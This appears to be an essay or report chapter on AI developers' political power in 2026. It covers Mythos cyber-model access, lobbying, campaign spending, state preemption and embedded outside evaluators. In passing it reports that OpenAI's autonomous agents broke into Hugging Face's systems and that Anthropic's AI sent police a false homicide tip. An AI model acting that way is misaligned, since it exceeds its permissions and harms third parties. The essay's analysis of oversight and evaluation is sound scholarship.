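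How large *v* − *w* is for a given gap in months depends on the task. A model from last summer can summarise letters to a ministry about as well as the newest one, so in administration the loss would be almost entirely the switching cost. In cybersecurity, the value of a model depends on what the attackers have. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. A defender with nothing better would have no head start over attackers, but one with the best closed model might have six months to find and repair the same flaws. Governments therefore depend on frontier developers much more for network defence than for administration.

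### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic showed how valuable that head start could be when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had used to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Because attackers could also use the model, Anthropic did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to share it with defenders instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

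All eleven named partners for Anthropic's Mythos model were American. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, describes governments asking for access within two weeks. Britain was the only country besides the United States to get it, through its AI Security Institute, which published its own tests. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on how to share the model. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency visited the company in San Francisco and learned how Mythos worked, but did not get to use it. Anthropic said that the organisations asking for access varied in their ability to evaluate such a model safely. Britain's years of investment in the institute probably helped, since it could offer Anthropic expert testing in return.

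Parts of the American government were also waiting for access to Mythos. In April, the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the chief executives of the biggest banks to warn them about the model. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury wanted to use the model to look for vulnerabilities. The Federal Reserve went without it for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions were already repairing their systems, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). But the National Security Agency was using it by late April, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The government caused some of the delay itself. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that agencies'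 technology chiefs had no clear instructions on how to get the model or use it.

Anthropic chose the first users itself, but it soon had to share the decision. In late April it proposed adding about 70 organisations, and White House officials objected, mainly over security, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June it announced a larger expansion, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) presents this as the result of several weeks of work with its partners and the American government.

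Ten days later Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the successor to the preview). The order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial reversal on 26 June. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September but not the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said that Britain's institute had not got 5.1 either, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

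Marciniak argues that a private company comes closest to governing when people need its service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and cannot appeal them. Mythos met all four conditions in April. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist at Argentina's central bank, complained to the New York Times that a company could restrict access to frontier AI on "opaque and unappealable" criteria. The June order changed who made the decision, but it did not give the agencies that wanted the model a better way to appeal.

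What Anthropic gained from its position is less clear. Amodei met White House officials in April, and by the end of that month the administration was working on a way to bring the company back into government. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Mythos a "separate national security moment", which let the government pursue the model without dropping its case against the company. Mythos may have helped persuade officials to talk to Anthropic, though the March injunction had given them other reasons to do so, and the model did not end the penalty against the company.

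One reason may be that Anthropic's lead was short. By July the AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, by the time it got Mythos 5, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and at least one company had one sooner.

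### What a large lead would change

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that competition among AI developers keeps any one of them from becoming too powerful, but that this competition may not last. She argues that as AI makes it easier to find software flaws, commit fraud, spread propaganda and kill people with drones, governments will need AI to protect the public from these threats. At present they can choose among suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and Cotra regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable.

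She expects this to change if AI systems speed up AI research enormously. A company that is a few months ahead when the speedup begins could make years' worth of progress, at today's pace, before its rivals caught up. Its rivals might still be only a few months behind, but their models would be much weaker.

To show the effect with the dependence measure, suppose the leader's model is worth 100 each month and the next-best model is always three months behind. As before, switching costs 60 and the disruption lasts 12 months. The faster the value of the leading model doubles, the less the older model is worth relative to it.

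| Time for a model's value to double | Value of a model three months behind | Loss if the leader withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84 | 251 |
| 3 months | 50 | 660 |
| 1 month | 12.5 | 1,110 |

Cotra describes two ways the leading company could then use its position. It might train its AI to be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the armed forces. Or it might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. The second possibility is not a case of power from supply, because a company that keeps its model secret has no customers to pressure.

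Cotra's argument depends on how much faster AI research becomes and on whether rivals stay behind. The experience with Mythos is slight evidence against a lasting lead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still needed large teams and long training runs in 2026, and a race in which AI did most of the research could go differently. Cotra also sees a drawback in the obvious remedy of keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves them less time to make their models safe. She proposes requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with outside inspectors checking both.

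### Open models, state capacity and compulsion

Open-weight models limit a supplier's power now because the government can always switch to one that is a few months behind the best closed model. They would limit it much less in the situation Cotra describes. In the table's last row, a model three months behind is worth only an eighth as much as the leading model. Open developers also rely partly on learning from closed models. thezvi thinks that Kimi K3's developer trained it partly on Claude's answers. If a leading company stopped selling its best model, open developers would lose that help at the same time as governments lost access.

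States can build their own AI capacity. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported a rush of interest in sovereign AI after the June order. Running a model is much easier than making one. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, enough in theory to run about 85 copies of a model that needs 64 chips. Training a rival to Claude would take far more compute, since Anthropic's training and research use billions of dollars' worth a year. For most governments, state-run AI therefore means running another developer's open model, which reduces the switching cost and the delay but does not narrow the gap with frontier models.

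A government can also compel its supplier. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the American president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. Courts have not settled whether the law could force a developer to retrain a model or remove its limits. Even if it could, the government could secure the current model more easily than the next one, which depends on researchers who may resign. Britain has no such power over a company based in San Francisco.

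The government would also have to compel a company early. Once the police and the military relied on that company's AI, officials would have to enforce an order against the company that supplies their enforcement tools. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thinks the government is more likely to act before then by partly or fully nationalising AI companies and controlling what their models are trained to value and when the models are released. He does not find this reassuring, because it would concentrate the same power in the executive branch.

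## Lobbying, campaign money and hiring

An AI developer can use lobbying, donations and the hiring of former officials to try to influence whether the government compels, sues or regulates it. These are forms of instrumental power, the most visible kind of business power because American law makes companies disclose much of what they spend on it. The disclosures give little evidence of what the companies gained.

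### How each channel works

A company can't persuade an official who won't meet it, so much of the lobbying effort goes into getting meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment on whether money helps. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters and told a randomly chosen group of the offices that these supporters were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

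The heads of the largest AI companies have direct access to the president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months in 2025 for permission to sell the company's H200 chips in China, and the Trump administration agreed that December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

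Lobbyists also do work that officials have no time for. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them research, draft text and political intelligence. On this account, lobbying changes how much these legislators get done more than what they believe. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Few offices can study them all, so an office may rely heavily on whoever offers a ready analysis.

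Campaign money can change who holds office and how sitting legislators behave. A committee that spends millions to defeat one legislator warns the others. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future, one of the largest pro-AI committees, wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If that works, some bills are never written, an effect as hard to observe as the structural power of business.

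Former officials bring a company knowledge of government and contacts within it. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients had been paying largely for the connection.

### Quiet politics

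Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a theory of when these methods succeed, based on a study of hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and few legislators understood them. Organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

Culpepper's explanation begins with salience, the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. If salience is low, a politician gains no votes by fighting business and has little reason to learn the subject. Technical rules help business further because legislators and journalists defer to managers, who know how companies work. Governments also tend to hand such subjects to informal working groups in which companies help write the rules. If salience rises, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and contacts count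 for less. In Culpepper's contrasting case, executive pay, newspapers covered the issue heavily and managers found it much harder to keep politicians out.

The theory predicts that AI companies will have more influence over the definition of a "frontier model" than over rules on chatbots that harm children, even though the definition may decide which companies a law covers. To test the theory, a researcher has to measure salience, or how much public attention an issue gets, separately from the outcome. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to label an issue quiet or noisy according to whether business won.

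Nvidia's exports fit the theory fairly well. In November 2026 Huang briefly lost his job over a personal scandal, which also put chip sales on the front pages. The leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But members of Congress had proposed several of these restrictions before the scandal, so the publicity may only have sped them up.

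*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy specialists about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned the capture of academic research. They mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The study shows what these specialists suspected, but it does not measure whether any of these methods changed a policy.

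### What lobbying budgets predict

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of lobbying. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. A side's resources were only weakly related to its success, and the richer side won about half the time.

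Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless, because existing policy already reflects past contests that wealthy groups often won, and lobbying today may mostly defend those gains. Rich and poor organisations also often work on the same side. The status quo was the strongest force, since policy had not changed after four years on about six in ten of the issues. A company that wants no federal AI law therefore starts with an advantage that does not depend on its budget.

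AI companies' lobbying budgets have grown quickly. The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures are the sum of the first quarter, from the Tech Oversight Project, and the second quarter, from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

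| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). For the same months, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, well below POGO's total of $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to accounting methods. Totals from different organisations are therefore hard to compare, though POGO's own series shows a rise of 61% in a year.

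More people are lobbying on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many of them worked for companies that use AI or fear it, so the count doesn't measure AI developers' strength.

European spending is smaller but also rising. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta was the largest spender, at €10 million. These figures cover the whole digital industry and every issue it lobbies on, including advertising and competition law.

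Lobbying budgets predict results poorly, as Anthropic and OpenAI show. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in 2025 and in each of the first three quarters of 2026. In that time, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and gave OpenAI a contract, and the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's best models. Anthropic may have spent more because it was in trouble, as Fuchs and Lederer would expect of a company short of other kinds of power. The $2.11 million it spent in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, so a lack of money can hardly be limiting its lobbying.

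The companies also lobby against one another. Anthropic favours tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Industry lobbying totals therefore include a good deal of money spent on opposing goals.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees opposed each other in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

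| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is very weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were in seats that their party wins 95% of the time, and the other eight were in even contests. It could have expected 42 wins without spending anything. The true split is probably different, but a committee can raise its success rate by choosing likely winners.

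The riskier candidates it backed did badly. It spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes Democratic gains across the country, so these candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

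The two networks' most expensive direct contest was a June primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First, on the AI safety side, spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Leading the Future won, but some of its donors pulled back. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it. Both networks mostly stayed out of direct contests in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

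Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The committee may still have gained access to both, and access is more useful to a group that wants to stop a bill than to one that wants to pass it.

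AI money was also only part of the technology industry's spending. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, put more than $445 million into the elections, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### Hiring former officials

Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that Anthropic hired several people in 2025 who had worked for President Biden, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI. The company then nearly hired a Republican as its head of government relations, but promoted an existing employee instead. The episode fits the finding about senators' former staff, since a connection loses value when the official leaves office, and it may do harm if the official's successors resent it.

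Anthropic later looked for Republican ties. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* reported that Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, had joined its board. He joined in February 2026, but his contacts did not prevent the Pentagon from designating the company a supply-chain risk that month.

OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, to lead a team on frontier policy and the company's own governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes Ball as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, so the hire isn't good evidence that he favoured OpenAI while in office. OpenAI has also recruited Democrats, including Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, for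 policy work in the north-eastern states (Axios, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career shows how hard it is to interpret these moves. He co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. Anthropic had endorsed the law before hiring him, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. A critic might think he expected a reward, but he may simply have agreed with the company, and counting moves doesn't reveal which. It would help to know whether officials who later joined AI companies had made friendlier decisions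 than colleagues who stayed.

### The fight over state AI laws

The industry used all these methods to try to stop American states from regulating AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the states wrote their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, complains that the laws conflict. Some require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry wants "preemption", meaning a federal law that overrides state laws.

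CCIA's economist also estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed. Lobbyists supply figures like this to busy offices, and a member of Congress who repeats the estimate may not know that it depends on that assumption.

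The first attempt to block state AI regulation was a ten-year ban that Senator Ted Cruz put into a large budget bill. It was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House's technology advisers supported it. Amelia Minkin of Issue One calculated that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying, on all subjects, in the first half of 2025. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

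The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exemptions for some state laws. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether, and in the end even Cruz voted to remove it. A vote on the five-year version might have been close.

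| Date | Attempt to limit state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress circulated new wording | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds | The order took effect |
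| By May 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act | Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one before any court ruled |
| May 2026 | CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law | The governor signed it |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, proposed to bar new state duties on the largest developers in three areas | In November its Democratic sponsor proposed to let stronger state laws stand |

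The companies disagreed. Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban, and the committee it funds spent heavily to defend Bores, the author of a state law. Anthropic may have believed that the states were right to act. It may also have had a commercial reason, because a developer that already publishes safety reports loses little from a law that makes its rivals do the same. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

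### Does salience explain the result?

Public opinion was against the companies from the start. Issue One cites polling in which about 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Such polls measure what people prefer. The best evidence of salience, meaning whether people care enough about the issue to vote on it, came from an NBC exit poll in November 2026. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres.

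The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its results may partly reflect anger about data centres' effect on electricity bills among voters who have never heard of preemption. Culpepper's theory concerns attention to the issue that officials are deciding, and nobody seems to have measured attention to preemption.

The timing also counts against salience as a full explanation. The industry suffered its worst defeat in July 2025, more than a year before the exit poll. The opponents who mattered then had reasons to oppose the ban that did not depend on a public outcry. Officials, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, were defending their own powers. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators also thought their states' AI laws were valuable or worried about losing broadband money.

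The industry also won very publicly with Trump's order of December 2025, which went against the majority in the polls. The order succeeded because the president already agreed with the companies and could act without a vote in Congress. Colorado's retreat fits the theory better, since the law was technical and the state rewrote it under pressure from lawsuits. But its governor, Jared Polis, had doubted the original law since signing it in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have given him a reason to do what he already wanted.

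Salience explains more of what happened after the election. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could require more but not less. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls the change "floor preemption". The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. The election also gave Democrats both houses of Congress, so the change of party control may explain Trahan's move as well as public anger does.

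Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the status quo usually prevails may explain more than either. The industry has needed Congress to act to override state AI laws, while its opponents have only had to block a bill. On federal regulation, supporters of new rules need Congress to act, and the industry only has to block them. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could still veto whatever passes. As of early December 2026, Congress has neither overridden state laws nor imposed its own duties on frontier developers.

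If a federal floor becomes law, someone will have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. A state might require stricter audits but looser incident reporting, and whether its law qualified would depend on definitions that few voters would read. Culpepper's theory suggests that the companies would do better in that argument than they did in the Senate in July 2025.

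## Expertise and the framing of AI policy

An official who must decide whether a state's audit rule protects people better than the federal one needs to know what each kind of audit would find. Most of the people who know work for AI developers, so the official will probably ask them. Strange would have placed officials' need for developers' expertise under the knowledge structure, and Culpepper's quiet politics also depends on it. This reliance gives developers influence whether or not they lobby.

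Developers can also influence which problem officials set out to solve. Congress will write different laws if it believes the United States is racing China than if it believes AI is advancing too fast to control.

### How officials interpret threats

Bell (2012), in *The Power of Ideas*, faulted theories of structural power for neglecting the government officials whom companies influence. He argued that the effect of even a threat to move investment depends on how officials interpret it. A minister has to judge whether the company would really leave, what the country would lose, and whether the policy is worth the loss.

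Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor applied this to British banks in *Taming the City?* (2015). Before 2008, ministers and regulators thought a large, lightly regulated financial sector was good for Britain, so they took seriously the banks' warnings that strict rules would drive them abroad. After the crisis, officials saw very large banks as a danger to taxpayers. They raised capital requirements and made big banks separate their high-street business from their trading. The banks could leave as easily as before, but officials were less afraid of losing them.

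HSBC considered moving its headquarters out of London in 2015 but decided in February 2016 to stay. Before it decided, the government announced cuts to a bank levy that HSBC disliked, so ministers may have feared that it would leave.

Marsh, Akram and Birkett, in *The structural power of business* (2017), argue that research on business power pays too little attention to defining structures, agents and ideas. This is a serious problem in the study of expertise, because beliefs that officials got from a company are partly a product of its position and can't count as a separate cause.

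Before 2008, regulators got much of their information from the banks. The Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. In *Masters of the Universe, Slaves of the Market* (2015), Bell and Hindmoor argue that many bankers in London and New York sincerely thought their holdings were safe. Regulators who rely on a company's information can therefore make serious mistakes even when nobody lies to them.

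### Persuasion and power

A company exercises power over an official when the official accepts its claim because only the company has the data, or because asking awkward questions might lead it to stop sharing information. But a company may also change an official's mind because it is right. This is persuasion if the official could check the claim, or would accept it from someone with nothing to gain.

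Researchers can look for a gap between what a company says publicly and what it believes privately. They can also watch what officials do once they have another source of information. For example, the Bank of England's own analysis gave British ministers a reason to discount the banks' warnings about capital rules.

An invented example shows how much an independent source can matter. Suppose that one new AI model in five is dangerous. Developers call every safe model safe, and they also call three in four of the dangerous ones safe, by mistake or on purpose. An official who hears that a model is safe should still put the chance of danger at about 16%:

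0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

If outside evaluators expose two-thirds of the false assurances, the chance falls to about 6%. If the company withholds so much that the evaluators expose only one-third, the chance is about 11%. The chance therefore depends on the evaluators' terms of access as well as their skill.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, states that the one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not explain how to do it. The companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves. Two people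 familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and one source thought Anthropic's talks had progressed by 8 October.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table combines NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* with the terms from OpenAI and its evaluators that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

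| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | METR may report on risks, incidents and company practices | Each group has an agreed subject; METR's first is misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Out of reach | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; employees, unless OpenAI approves or is told |
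| Publication | METR needs no approval, but SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports, but may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute the cuts publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run.

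Payment is another difference. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic held that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless pays Accenture, and that it has acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. One contract matters little to a firm of Accenture's size but could matter a lot to a small evaluator.

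OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

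Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they got a more complete set of records only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

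### A report with most of the evidence removed

METR's work on Anthropic's research speed, which began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, shows how redaction can limit outside scrutiny. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular deletion.

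The public and private versions of an earlier document also differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

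A legislator who relied on the August statement alone would have missed that uncertainty. METR narrowed the gap, but only because Anthropic had let it read the private version.

### What governments can check for themselves

A government institute can test any open-weight model without the developer's permission. To test a closed model, even Britain's AI Security Institute needs the developer's cooperation, and for American models it may also need Washington's, as the limits on access to Mythos showed. Testing a finished model can show that it can break into a computer network, but not how fast the developer's unreleased models are improving or whether staff ignored a warning during training.

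The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. The Commission still needs people who can interpret what they find, and it competes with the companies it regulates to hire them.

Companies now do most of the basic research as well. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, according to the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026).

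Officials also depend on companies to report accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House then told AI companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Even with such an order, officials need another way to learn of incidents that a company conceals.

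### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Post-quantum encryption uses different problems, which experts chose to withstand future quantum computers. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they might with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work.

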